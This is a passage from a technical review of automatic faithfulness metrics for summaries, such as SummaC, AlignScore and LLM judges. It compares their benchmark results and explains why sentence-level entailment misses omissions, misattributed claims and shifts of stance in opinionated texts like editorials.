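| SummEval | CNN/DM | 850 | 90.6% | 0.70 | Three annotators all gave it 5 out of 5 for consistency |
| FRANK | Both | 1,575 | 33.2% | 0.53 | Most of three crowd workers found no error |

The agreement figures are values of Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 if annotators agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. FactCC and Polytope have no figure because each summary has a single label. For FactCC, the researchers first tried crowd workers, but did the labelling themselves because the workers agreed so little.

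The rules are not equivalent. A SummEval summary with two scores of 5 and one of 4 counts as unfaithful, but a FRANK summary counts as faithful even if one worker in three found an error. Polytope includes omissions among its accuracy errors, so a summary with no false statements can be labelled unfaithful because it leaves something out. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, relabelled such summaries as faithful when they reused the dataset, since omission is a matter of coverage. The original rule probably helps explain why so few Polytope summaries count as faithful.

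### A separate threshold for each dataset

Laban and colleagues measured balanced accuracy using a different threshold for each dataset, choosing the one that worked best on the summaries set aside for tuning. This is a reasonable way to compare metrics, because each is scored at a threshold that suits it. But it requires labelled summaries from the same corpus, which a newspaper checking summaries of its editorials is unlikely to have.

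Here is an invented example of what the procedure can hide. In corpus A, faithful summaries score between 0.7 and 0.9 and unfaithful ones between 0.4 and 0.6. In corpus B, faithful summaries score between 0.4 and 0.6 and unfaithful ones between 0.1 and 0.3. With thresholds of 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B, the metric's balanced accuracy is 100% on both. If someone uses A's threshold on corpus B, every summary is classified as unfaithful and balanced accuracy drops to 50%. ROC-AUC doesn't reveal the problem either, because it is 1 within each corpus.

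Tang and colleagues found that the best threshold was higher for CNN/DM than for XSum with every metric they examined. XSum summaries depart further from the wording of their articles, so even the faithful ones tend to score low. Faithful summaries of editorials may well score low too if they condense an argument into new words, and a threshold from CNN/DM would then reject too many of them.

A calibrated score of 0.85 means that summaries with that score have an average quality of 0.85. Liu, Brahma and Henao (2026), in *Calibrating Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Summarization*, argue that applying one calibration correction to all texts can overcorrect some kinds of content and undercorrect others. They group similar documents and fit a separate correction to each group. Their targets are scores from other automatic metrics, not human labels, so the method could make a metric that needs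 little compute match the scores of one that needs more, without making either accurate on editorials.

### SummaC's results, and AlignScore's a year later

The table shows two sets of results on the benchmark. Laban and colleagues measured balanced accuracy. Zha and colleagues later measured ROC-AUC for a wider range of metrics, including ROUGE-1 as a simple baseline. Both measures are out of 100 here, and random guessing would score about 50.

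| Dataset | SummaC-ZS, balanced accuracy | SummaC-Conv, balanced accuracy | ROUGE-1, ROC-AUC | SummaC-Conv, ROC-AUC | AlignScore, ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 70.4 | 64.7 | 69.7 | 67.2 | 86.4 |
| XSumFaith | 58.4 | 66.4 | 64.5 | 70.3 | 75.8 |
| Polytope | 62.0 | 62.7 | 82.5 | 81.8 | 92.4 |
| FactCC | 83.8 | 89.5 | 75.8 | 92.3 | 93.7 |
| SummEval | 78.7 | 81.7 | 87.2 | 86.1 | 91.7 |
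| FRANK | 79.0 | 81.6 | 85.0 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| **Average** | 72.1 | 74.4 | 77.4 | 81.0 | 88.6 |

SummaC-Conv's average of 74.4% was the best result of its time, five points above QuestEval, a question-answering metric, but is now mainly of historical interest. Its results varied widely across datasets. The highest, 89.5%, was on FactCC, which also supplied SummaC-Conv's training examples and the validation data that Laban and colleagues used to choose its settings. That advantage can't fully explain the high score, since SummaC-ZS had no such training and still reached 83.8%.

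SummaC-Conv's worst result, 62.7% on Polytope, may reflect the dataset more than the metric. QuestEval scored 70.3% there, and it also generates questions from the source and checks whether the summary answers them, so it should detect omissions. But Zha and colleagues found the reverse when they measured ROC-AUC, with QuestEval at 77.0 and SummaC-Conv at 81.8. A badly placed threshold could also explain the low score, because only about 40 of the 634 summaries available for tuning were faithful.

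AlignScore had an average ROC-AUC of 88.6, well ahead of the next best metric, UniEval (84.6), and of SummaC-Conv (81.0). Its smaller base model scored 87.4, so most of the improvement does not depend on model size.

ROUGE-1 only counts shared words, yet it beat SummaC-Conv on CoGenSumm, Polytope and SummEval. Seven of the 23 summarisers in SummEval were extractive, and abstractive summaries of CNN/DM articles also tend to stay close to the source, so words that don't appear in the source are a fairly good sign of an error. They would be a much less reliable sign in summaries that paraphrase freely, and ROUGE-1 scored only 64.5 on XSumFaith.

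Zha and colleagues also compared AlignScore with early LLM judges. On SummEval, G-Eval with GPT-4 had a rank correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, against 0.47 for AlignScore. AlignScore did better on the summaries collected by Wang, Cho and Lewis, with 0.57 against 0.54 for XSum and 0.74 against 0.69 for CNN/DM. These results were impressive for a model with 355 million parameters, but LLM judges have improved greatly since then and AlignScore has not changed.

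### AlignScore's lead depends on the kind of text

Only five of the 11 datasets in *TRUE* consist of news summaries, and three of those five overlap with the SummaC benchmark. Of the other six, three contain chatbot replies that should agree with a passage from Wikipedia, two contain claims to check against Wikipedia, and one contains pairs of similar sentences that may or may not mean the same thing.

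AlignScore averaged 87.4 on *TRUE* and SummaC-Conv 82.5. But AlignScore's training data included material from three of the datasets. Without those three, the averages fall to 83.8 and 78.7. Splitting the remaining eight datasets by kind of text gives these average ROC-AUCs:

| Metric | News summaries (5 datasets) | Chatbot replies (3 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 84.8 | 82.1 |
| SummaC-Conv | 77.8 | 80.1 |
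| SummaC-ZS | 74.8 | 84.0 |

SummaC-ZS is the weakest of the three metrics on news but the best on chatbot replies. It beats AlignScore on all three chatbot datasets, including DialFact, which Zha and colleagues cite as evidence that AlignScore generalises well to new kinds of text. AlignScore still scores well on DialFact, but the ranking from news doesn't carry over, so a user can't assume that the best metric for news will be the best for other kinds of text.

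Results also vary between kinds of dialogue. On SAMSum, a dataset of everyday chat conversations with summaries, AlignScore had a Pearson correlation of 0.45 with human ratings, compared with 0.14 for SummaC-ZS and 0.12 for SummaC-Conv. (Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.) The smaller AlignScore model's correlation was only 0.24. A chatbot's reply usually depends on one short passage, but a summary of a chat has to combine several people's messages, and SummaC's sentence-by-sentence method seems poorly suited to that.

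*ED-FAITH* (Huang, Celikyilmaz and Li, 2022) had already reported a similar failure in other metrics. CTC's rank correlation with human judgements was 0.43 on CNN/DM but only 0.11 on SAMSum. BARTScore's correlation on SAMSum rose from 0.18 to 0.33 after it was trained on summaries of chats. This experiment did not include SummaC or AlignScore, but it suggests that some of the loss comes from unfamiliar text and that suitable training data can recover part of it.

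*TRUE* also grouped examples by source length and found that its three best metrics, including SummaC-ZS, all became less accurate once sources exceeded 200 tokens. Most newspaper columns are several times longer than that.

### Accuracy on newer summarisers

Many of the summaries in the SummaC benchmark come from systems that were already obsolete when the benchmark appeared. To see whether this mattered, Tang and colleagues built AggreFact, which combines nine datasets of labelled news summaries, including five of the six in SummaC. They divided the summaries into three groups by the technology that produced them. The first group comes from systems that predate the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. The second comes from early Transformers, and the third from BART, PEGASUS and T5, the strongest summarisers before chatbots. The table shows balanced accuracy,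 with a separate threshold for each dataset and group.

| Summarisers | SummaC-ZS, CNN/DM | SummaC-Conv, CNN/DM | SummaC-ZS, XSum | SummaC-Conv, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Transformers | 76.3 | 78.9 | 53.3 | 67.5 |
| Early Transformers | 76.5 | 69.8 | 51.4 | 64.6 |
| BART, PEGASUS and T5 | 63.3 | 70.3 | 56.1 | 67.0 |

On CNN/DM, SummaC-ZS scores 13 points lower on the newest group of summarisers than on the oldest, and SummaC-Conv scores nearly nine points lower. The average drop across all the metrics tested was about ten points. Tang and colleagues attribute this to a shift from obvious mistakes, such as repetition, in old summarisers to subtler ones in newer summarisers. The oldest group supplies about 70% of the CNN/DM test summaries, so an overall average mostly reflects errors that current systems no longer make.

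There is no such decline on XSum. SummaC-Conv is about as accurate on the newest group as on the oldest, and SummaC-ZS is close to chance throughout. Metrics therefore do not always get worse as summarisers improve, and the declines occurred where the metrics had previously done well.

When Tang and colleagues also tried a single threshold for each metric on the newest group, SummaC-Conv's accuracy on CNN/DM fell from 70.3% to 61.0%, with a margin of error of about four points. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) rechecked a subset of AggreFact by hand and estimated that at least 6% of the benchmark's samples have the wrong human label.

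### Where SummaC and AlignScore rank now

The most useful later comparison comes from *MiniCheck*, which introduced a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact. Its original version has about 13,000 test claims from ten datasets. Two of these datasets contain news summaries from AggreFact's newest group. Two from *TofuEval* contain large language models' summaries of broadcast interviews and city council meetings. The other six mostly contain statements by chatbots and search engines, which a metric has to check against web pages or Wikipedia.

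For their main results, the developers fixed each metric's threshold at the midpoint of its possible scores, usually 0.5, because a practical fact-checker should work on new text without adjustment. They tested tuned thresholds separately. They also gave SummaC paragraphs instead of single source sentences, which improved its results. The table shows balanced accuracy, and all columns except the second use the fixed threshold.

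| Metric | All ten datasets | All ten, tuned | CNN/DM | XSum | Interviews | Council meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | – | 66.7 | 76.5 | 71.4 | 79.9 |
| MiniCheck | 74.7 | 75.1 | 69.9 | 74.3 | 73.6 | 77.3 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 | 72.2 | 52.4 | 71.4 | 69.2 | 72.6 |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9 | 70.4 | 51.1 | 61.5 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
| SummaC-Conv | 62.1 | 71.3 | 65.2 | 54.5 | 63.7 | 62.8 |

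Without tuning, AlignScore ranked eighth of the 18 systems compared, SummaC-ZS tenth and SummaC-Conv sixteenth. AlignScore was slightly more accurate than GPT-3.5 and slightly less accurate than Claude 2.1.

Tuning the threshold raises SummaC-Conv by 9.2 points, putting it ahead of SummaC-ZS and less than a point behind AlignScore. SummaC-Conv evidently separates supported from unsupported claims fairly well, but the best threshold varies by dataset. Someone with a few hundred labelled summaries could reasonably use either SummaC-Conv or AlignScore. Without any labelled summaries, SummaC-Conv is a poor choice, and AlignScore is safer but still unreliable. On CNN/DM with the fixed threshold, AlignScore was barely better than guessing, even though its reputation rests on this kind of text. Only about 56 of the 558 CNN/DM test summaries are unfaithful, so this result is less precise than it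 looks, but even tuning raised AlignScore to only 62.6%.

The interviews and council meetings are the closest thing to opinionated text in these benchmarks, and the metrics do no worse on them than on news. AlignScore's 69.2% and 72.6% lie on either side of its average for the whole benchmark. This is mildly encouraging for using the metrics on speech that contains opinions. But these figures cover every kind of statement, including plain reports of who spoke or what the council scheduled, so a metric could do well overall and still be inaccurate on the opinions.

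AlignScore can also be improved without making it larger. MiniCheck's developers further trained its underlying model on their 14,000 artificial examples, less than 0.3% of the number used in its original training, and its accuracy without tuning rose from 70.4% to 72.7%. No one has shown that the same approach would work for attribution or stance, but trying it would take few resources.

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* extends the ranking to language models from 2024 and adds an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger relative of MiniCheck, ranks first, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2. Both of those language models outperform GPT-4, so SummaC and AlignScore are further from the top than in the original comparison. They are still convenient baselines that need little compute, but they are no longer the most accurate metrics even among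 small models.

### Summaries by recent language models

FaithBench is a harder test. It contains ten summaries of each of 75 articles, written by ten language models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and human annotators marked the unsupported content. The articles were chosen because existing detectors often disagreed about their summaries. The best detector tested had a balanced accuracy of only 62%. Because the cases are difficult, this figure does not measure how accurate detectors are on ordinary summaries.

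LLM judges can do much better on the same cases when they are given examples that people have already annotated. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) does this with a method called FaithJudge. Balanced accuracy was 84.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, 79.5% with GPT-4o, and 60.8% with the smallest Llama model. A majority vote of three judges reached 80.7%, less than the best single judge. However, FaithJudge depends on human annotations, so it has the same practical problem as tuned thresholds.

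All of these benchmarks use summaries by models from 2024 or earlier. Given the decline that Tang and colleagues found on CNN/DM, the published accuracies may not apply to models from 2026, whose errors are probably rarer and harder to spot. The benchmarks don't show whether SummaC and AlignScore perform even worse on those errors.

### What kinds of text the benchmarks contain

| Kind of source | Datasets | Used in | Opinion in the source |
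|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | CNN/DM, XSum | All the benchmarks above except FaithBench use one or both | Quoted and reported views |
| Wikipedia passages | FEVER, VitaminC, PAWS, BEGIN, Q², DialFact, REVEAL | *TRUE*, LLM-AggreFact | Little |
| Web pages and search results | WiCE, ClaimVerify, ExpertQA, LFQA, FactCheck-GPT | LLM-AggreFact | Possible, but without separate labels |
| Broadcast interviews | *TofuEval* (MediaSum) | LLM-AggreFact | Frequent |
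| City council meetings | *TofuEval* (MeetingBank) | LLM-AggreFact | Frequent |
| Everyday chat | SAMSum | AlignScore's additional tests | Personal remarks |

Some smaller benchmarks cover more than news. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) lists one, GenAudit, that includes Reddit posts and clinical conversations. Reddit posts contain opinions, but a collection of them doesn't test whether a metric can accurately score summaries of arguments.

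None of the datasets in the table consists of editorials, campaign speeches or product reviews. In the original LLM-AggreFact, 1,498 of 12,949 test claims, or about 12%, come from interviews and council meetings. Many of those claims concern ordinary facts, so the two datasets contain less opinion than that figure suggests. News articles also contain some opinion in quotations, but none of the benchmarks scores those sentences separately.

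*TRUE* goes further and removes some opinion by keeping only verifiable replies in its version of DialFact and dropping personal ones. Personal remarks remained in the other dialogue datasets, where the researchers found that they caused errors. One chatbot correctly repeated a passage's cautious statement that therapy and exercise might help some patients, then added "so I'm going to try that for now". SummaC wrongly marked the reply as inconsistent, probably because of the addition. Ten of the 62 dialogue replies in the researchers' error analysis had this problem. This finding doesn't transfer directly to summaries of editorials, where the opinions come from the source, but it shows that a metric may treat a harmless personal remark as a factual error.

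Laban and colleagues acknowledged the restriction to news and hoped that researchers would study inconsistency in summaries of legal and scholarly documents. Tang and colleagues made a similar appeal for dialogue and medical evidence. They reasoned that summaries of different kinds of text contain different mixtures of errors, so each kind needs its own labelled data. This reasoning applies equally to editorials.

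## What sentence-level support cannot register

The formulas for SummaC and AlignScore partly determine how they would score a summary of an editorial, which the news benchmarks can't show. Both SummaC-ZS and AlignScore give each summary sentence the score of its best match in the source, then average these scores. Some faults in a summary cannot lower that average, however good the underlying model is, and others lower it only if the model scores a certain kind of sentence correctly.

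### The rent-cap summaries, scored

The table gives values for each distinct sentence in the five summaries of the rent-cap editorial. **All the values are illustrative** and did not come from a model. The third column gives the highest entailment probability from any single sentence of the editorial, as in SummaC-ZS. The fourth gives the value when the whole editorial is treated as one chunk, as AlignScore would treat it.

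| Summary sentence | Appears in | Best single sentence | Whole editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlords say a rent cap will stop new building. | Fair, softened | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The writer replies that building slowed elsewhere in the first year but recovered by the third. | Fair, softened | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Families are being thrown out of their homes, the writer says, and the council should pass the cap. | Fair, claim as fact | 0.50 | 0.95 |
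| A rent cap will stop new building. | Claim as fact | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| The writer agrees with landlords that building slowed in the first year elsewhere. | Concession only | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Some families are moving, the writer says, and the council should pass the cap. | Softened | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| The writer opposes the rent cap. | Reversed | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Two of the fair summary's sentences get only 0.50 in the third column because each combines two sentences of the editorial. The bare claim about building gets 0.90 there on the assumption that the model infers it from "Landlords say". It gets 0.35 in the fourth column on the assumption that the rebuttal, now in view, makes the model more cautious. Averaging gives these scores:

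| Summary | Sentence by sentence | Whole editorial as one chunk |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | (0.99 + 0.50 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.66 | (0.99 + 0.95 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.96 |
| Claim as fact | (0.90 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.70 | (0.35 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.65 |
| Concession only | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Softened | (0.99 + 0.50 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.63 | (0.99 + 0.95 + 0.70) / 3 = 0.88 |
| Reversed | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The rule should catch the reversed summary and pass the concession-only one. With sentence-by-sentence matching, the concession-only summary even scores higher than the fair summary, because it makes one simple statement that one source sentence supports. The results for the claim-as-fact and softened summaries depend on the assumed values. If the sentence-level model scored the bare claim 0.10 instead of 0.90, the claim-as-fact summary's score would drop from 0.70 to 0.30.

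However, a low score for the reversed summary doesn't prove that a metric detects stance. "The writer supports the rent cap" would be a correct summary, but the editorial never says that explicitly either. A model that can't infer support for the cap from "the council should pass the cap" would give both summaries a low score. The better test is whether the correct summary scores higher than the reversed one.

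### What a summary leaves out

Sentence-level support metrics score only the sentences in a summary, and each score depends only on that sentence and the source. A summary made up of fully supported sentences therefore gets a perfect score, whatever it leaves out.

Leaving things out can even raise the score, because deleting a sentence that scored below the average raises the average. With sentence-by-sentence matching, deleting the second and third sentences of the fair summary raises its score from 0.66 to 0.99 and leaves only "Landlords say a rent cap will stop new building." The deleted sentences, which held the rebuttal and the thesis, scored low because they combined several parts of the argument, as a good summary of an editorial should. This is a concern for anyone who uses such a score to train a summariser or choose between summaries.

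Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, make the same point about AlignScore and similar metrics, that an omitted fact leaves no words in the summary to check. They also tested several methods on 80 pairs of meeting summaries in which one summary included a particular fact and the other omitted it. The fact was a qualification in 24 pairs and the reason for a decision in another 24. Their stand-in for AlignScore had a ROC-AUC of only 0.594. This result isn't evidence about AlignScore itself, because the stand-in was a smaller model and compared the summary with the missing fact, whereas AlignScore compares the summary with the source. The case against AlignScore here rests on its formula alone.

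LLM judges don't use this formula, but they have a similar weakness. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave judges transcripts of medical consultations along with two versions of each clinical note, one clean and one with a single error. When the error was an addition or alteration, judges scored the flawed version lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the judge's design. When it was an omission, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Rewording the prompt and taking votes made little difference. Detection improved when the system listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

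SummaC and AlignScore can be defended on the grounds that omission is a matter of coverage, which they were never presented as measuring. A metric that penalised omissions would also measure faithfulness poorly. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes a text-similarity model that learned to treat missing information as a difference in meaning. It scored a summary of a football story at 0.45 because the article contained further details, although experts had rated the summary 5 out of 5 for consistency. Every summary leaves out details, so the model is unsuitable for judging summaries.

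The reply works for ordinary omissions but not for the concession-only summary. If each of the editorial's five sentences counts as a key point, the formulas of Ri and colleagues give this summary a coverage of 0.2, because it includes one point of five, and a faithfulness of 1, because it adds nothing unsupported. A summary consisting only of "The council should pass the cap" gets the same two scores. Even perfect measures of coverage and faithfulness would therefore rank the two summaries equally, although the first misleads readers about the writer's position and the second states it. To separate them, a measure would have to give some key points more weight than others.

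### Two sides, and who is speaking

Suppose a news report says, "Landlords say the cap will stop new building. Tenants say it will not." A summary that states "The cap will stop new building" has a match in the first sentence, and one that states the opposite has a match in the second. If the model treats a report of a claim as entailing the claim, both summaries might score 0.90, and so might a summary that makes both statements. A metric that keeps only the best match for each statement can count both as supported, even though no consistent text entails a statement and its negation.

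SummaC could also use the NLI model's contradiction probabilities, which Laban and colleagues found slightly helpful on news with some models. On opinionated text, these probabilities would probably make the scores less reliable. If the model ignores who is speaking, each side's claim contradicts the other's, and a fair summary of the dispute would score lower for including both.

More generally, the maximum has no term for the speaker. A quotation may run for several sentences with the speaker named only once. If a landlord's quotation includes "The cap is theft", that sentence looks like the writer's own assertion once the metric separates it from its neighbours, and a summary that repeats it as fact matches it perfectly. When the attribution is in the same sentence, as in "Landlords say a rent cap will stop new building", the result depends entirely on the NLI model.

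Both arguments therefore assume that NLI models mishandle attribution. If the models handled it correctly, an unattributed claim from either side would score low whenever the source named the speaker in the same passage. A summary could still omit one side and report the other with attribution.

### Do NLI models infer "p" from "X says that p"?

Linguists call a verb veridical if the statement it introduces must be true. "Realise that" is veridical and "say that" is not. In *How well do NLI models capture verb veridicality?*, Ross and Pavlick (2019) took about 1,500 sentences containing 137 verb constructions like these and paired each sentence with the statement inside it, such as "He knows that the answer is 5" with "The answer is 5". People rated how likely each statement was to be true, and Ross and Pavlick compared these ratings with the predictions of a BERT model trained on MNLI. MNLI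 also supplies training data for SummaC's default model and AlignScore.

Constructions such as "say that", "claim that", "argue that", "try to" and "hope to" should license no conclusion about whether what follows them is true. In sentences without negation that used these constructions, BERT's label matched the human one only 21% of the time. The model tended to predict entailment with near certainty.

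People lean the same way, though less strongly. When told that the GAO, a US government watchdog, "has indicated that it is unwilling to compromise", they rated the statement that it is unwilling at 1.7 on a scale from -2 to 2. That seems reasonable, since an organisation knows its own intentions. Accepting the landlords' forecast would be much less reasonable, since the editorial's writer reports it in order to dispute it. Treating reported claims as true does little harm in ordinary news but could be a serious fault with argumentative sources.

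*Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues, 2026) used DeBERTa, an MNLI-trained model, to check statements that language models had drawn from short texts. From "The sales associate accused the girl of stealing", DeBERTa inferred that the girl steals. Given the concession "Even though she had homework to do that night, Jesse helped Skylar study", it wrongly assigned a high probability of contradiction to the statement that Jesse had homework. These are selected examples, not error rates, but accusations and concessions are common in editorials.

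Training can reduce the problem. The CommitmentBank is a collection of passages labelled for how far a speaker is committed to a statement that appears inside a question, a negation, a conditional or a modal phrase such as "might". *Evaluating BERT for natural language inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2019) reports that a BERT model trained only on MNLI classified 77.6% of the test items correctly, rising to 91.2% after further training on just 250 CommitmentBank items. People scored 98.9%. The models still did poorly when the speaker was committed neither way, the category closest to "landlords say", but the test set had only 16 such items. *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (2021) reports 100% accuracy for BERT after training on artificial examples. The test examples came from the same artificial set, so the result shows that models can learn the pattern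 but doesn't establish that they will recognise it in a newspaper.

Large language models treat hearsay somewhat differently from information presented as fact, even without special training. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave 15 model configurations a new piece of information and measured how far it moved their probability for a related hypothesis. In 13 configurations, the probability moved 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less when the information followed "Someone said that" than when the prompt presented it as something learned. The difference was smaller or absent in the other two. This is mildly encouraging for LLM judges, but the task was to update a belief, whereas a judge has to decide whether a report of a claim supports the claim itself.

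None of these experiments ran AlignScore. Its defenders have a good reply to both arguments, which is that its larger chunks usually keep a quotation with its speaker and often keep a claim with its rebuttal. But if a long source has the claim and its rebuttal in different chunks, AlignScore keeps the score from the chunk without the rebuttal. In the illustration, the bare claim's score could then rise from 0.35 back to 0.90. The larger chunks also help only if the model uses the attribution they contain.

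### One reversed sentence in a long summary

The reversed summary scores 0.03 because it has only one sentence. In a longer summary, averaging can hide a reversed stance just as it can hide a fabricated sentence. If one of *n* sentences reverses the stance and scores *l*, while the others each score *h*, the average is

*h* − (*h* − *l*) / *n*.

With *h* = 0.95 and *l* = 0.03, a three-sentence summary scores 0.64, a five-sentence summary 0.77 and a ten-sentence summary 0.86. The penalty shrinks as the summary grows, but the damage to a reader's understanding may not, because someone who wrongly believes that the writer opposes the cap will misread the other nine sentences too.

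Zha and colleagues average the sentence scores so that one inconsistent sentence doesn't dominate and the result roughly reflects the proportion of the summary that the source supports. This is sensible if all sentences matter equally. Both SummaC-ZS and AlignScore also let users who care most about stance look at the individual sentence scores and report the lowest.

The evidence against using the lowest sentence score is weaker than it looks. On Laban and colleagues' news benchmark, using the lowest score was about three points less accurate than using the average. But using the highest score worked about as well as using the lowest, with a balanced accuracy of 69.1%, even though it ignores errors in every other sentence. This is probably because the benchmark's summaries are short, usually three sentences or fewer, and a one-sentence summary has the same lowest, highest and average score.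 The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about which rule is best for a ten-sentence summary of a speech.

### Softer and harsher words

A strict entailment test checks whether a summary's statement must be true if the source's statement is. A strong statement generally entails a weaker one, so the test passes many understatements. If an editorial says families are being "thrown out of their homes" and the summary says they are "losing their homes", the summary has changed the tone without adding anything false. If the editorial had said only that families were losing their homes, "thrown out" would add a claim about how it happened. A summariser could therefore get a perfect score after toning down every condemnation, but not after sharpening them. Some loaded terms pass whether the summary adds or removes them. "Tax relief" and "a tax cut" can describe the same policy, but only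 "tax relief" implies that the tax was a burden.

Some evaluators exclude tone on purpose. The LLM judge prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) states that "Stylistic paraphrasing is acceptable; only factual content matters." *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) makes a less sharp distinction, with a separate class for summaries that are hard to judge, including ones that omit important qualifications or reorder information in a way that seems to change its significance.

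But a change of tone often changes the content as well, and then strict entailment can fail. "Moving" suggests a choice, which "thrown out" rules out. NLI models learn from people's informal judgements, so such suggestions may affect their scores even where a logician would ignore them. That is why the softened sentence gets 0.70 in the illustration and not 0.95. Softening can therefore lower the score, but a loose, harmless paraphrase could also score 0.70. A drop would show that the wording had moved away from the source, but not that the summary had lost the writer's anger.

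### Summaries made only of copied sentences

Extractive summaries are an almost pure test of these arguments. A copied sentence is its own best match, so both SummaC-ZS and AlignScore should give it an entailment probability close to 1. Every extractive summary should therefore score near the maximum, including misleading ones.

Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, collected 1,600 summaries that 16 extractive systems had made from 100 CNN/DM articles. Two annotators checked each summary for five types of fault and found at least one in 30.3% of them.

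| Fault | What goes wrong | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "she" or "that" refers to something different from what it meant in the article | 3.9% |
| Incomplete coreference | Such a word has no clear referent in the summary | 15.4% |
| Incorrect discourse | A linking word or sentence fragment attaches to the wrong neighbour | 1.1% |
| Incomplete discourse | A linking word such as "but" has lost the statement it responds to | 10.7% |
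| Other misleading information | The selection gives a wrong impression, for instance of the outcome or the sentiment | 4.9% |

One article described an expedition to remove rubbish from Mount Everest. A system that could copy parts of sentences joined two phrases from the article, "More than 200 climbers have died" and "to clean up the trash", which falsely suggested that the climbers had died while cleaning. They had died trying to reach the summit.

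Zhang and colleagues count only incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse as failures of entailment, and these affect about 5% of the summaries. The article still entails summaries that have only the other faults. If faithfulness is defined as entailment, a metric should therefore pass most of the faulty summaries, and the 30.3% figure depends on a broader definition. In an editorial, though, the faults that only the broader definition covers are often the important ones. For example, the sentence "But it recovered by the third year" is a rebuttal in the rent-cap editorial and nearly meaningless on its own.

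The system that copied the first three sentences of each article was the safest, because the opening of a news report usually makes sense by itself. The same method would be less safe for editorials. The first three sentences of the rent-cap editorial give the landlords' claim, the concession and the rebuttal, but not the writer's conclusion that the council should pass the cap.

Zhang and colleagues compared five existing metrics with the human labels. They did not run SummaC, and AlignScore did not yet exist. The most similar metrics they tested were FactCC and DAE, an entailment metric that checks grammatical relations between words. The table shows rank correlations, signed so that a positive number means the metric agreed with the annotators. The last column gives the correlation with the number of different faults in each summary.

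| Metric | Misleading information | All five faults |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| FactCC | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| DAE | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| QuestEval | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| BERTScore (precision) | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| SentiBias | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| ExtEval | 0.05 | 0.46 |

The two entailment metrics hardly responded to the faults, as expected from the argument. BERTScore did better, which is a little surprising for a similarity measure, but its correlation with misleading information was only 0.12.

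ExtEval, Zhang and colleagues' metric for extractive summaries, adds up four scores. Two of them compare what pronouns and similar words refer to in the summary and in the article, using a program to identify the referents. Another detects linking words and sentence fragments that have lost their context. These three checks account for most of ExtEval's success because they directly detect the faults that the annotators labelled most often.

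The fourth score, SentiBias, is the only one that measures tone. A sentiment model rates how positive each sentence is, and SentiBias takes the absolute difference between the average for the summary and the average for the article. Its rank correlation with the "misleading" label was 0.11, no better than BERTScore's, and two other sentiment models did worse. This is partly because the annotators often disagreed about the label. Both applied it to only 79 summaries, and just one applied it to another 70, even after they had seen each other's answers.

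Apart from any problem with its labels, SentiBias would also have trouble with an editorial because it averages the sentiment of everyone in the text, so the opponents' complaints count as much as the writer's. The summary "The council should pass the cap" states the thesis exactly but could score lower because it is calmer than the editorial as a whole. The false summary "The writer opposes the rent cap" could score higher because it sounds negative, like much of the editorial.

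## Experiments that edit summaries and watch the score

The formulas for SummaC and AlignScore suggest how an omission or a softened phrase should affect the score, but real models may behave differently. To test this, an experimenter edits a summary in a known way and scores both versions against the same source. The score should fall if the edit adds an error, rise if it corrects one, and hardly move if it doesn't change the facts.

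Because both versions share a source and most of their words, any difference in score must come from the edit. The method can therefore show which changes a metric responds to, including cues unrelated to faithfulness. Since the experimenter decides how many of each change to include, the results can't show how often real summarisers make them. The method also relies on the edits doing what the experimenter intended, and edits that add a negation often don't.

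### One planted error at a time

In *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers to add one error to a CNN/DM reference summary while changing as little as possible. This produced 889 pairs of original and edited summaries. For 693 of them, the workers had to make a specified type of error, such as a wrong name, place or verb. For the other 196, they could make any error they liked.

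The table gives two measures for each group. Consistency is the percentage of pairs in which the flawed version scores lower. ROC-AUC (out of 100 here) measures how well the score separates faithful from flawed summaries across all articles.

| Metric | Consistency, specified errors | Consistency, free choice | ROC-AUC, specified errors | ROC-AUC, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 91.9 | 93.4 | 60.1 | 57.4 |
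| QAFactEval | 84.0 | 85.7 | 71.5 | 71.2 |
| SummaC | 68.4 | 73.0 | 55.9 | 56.9 |
| ROUGE-2 | 67.2 | 68.9 | 53.2 | 54.0 |
| FactCC | 59.5 | 48.0 | 57.2 | 51.5 |

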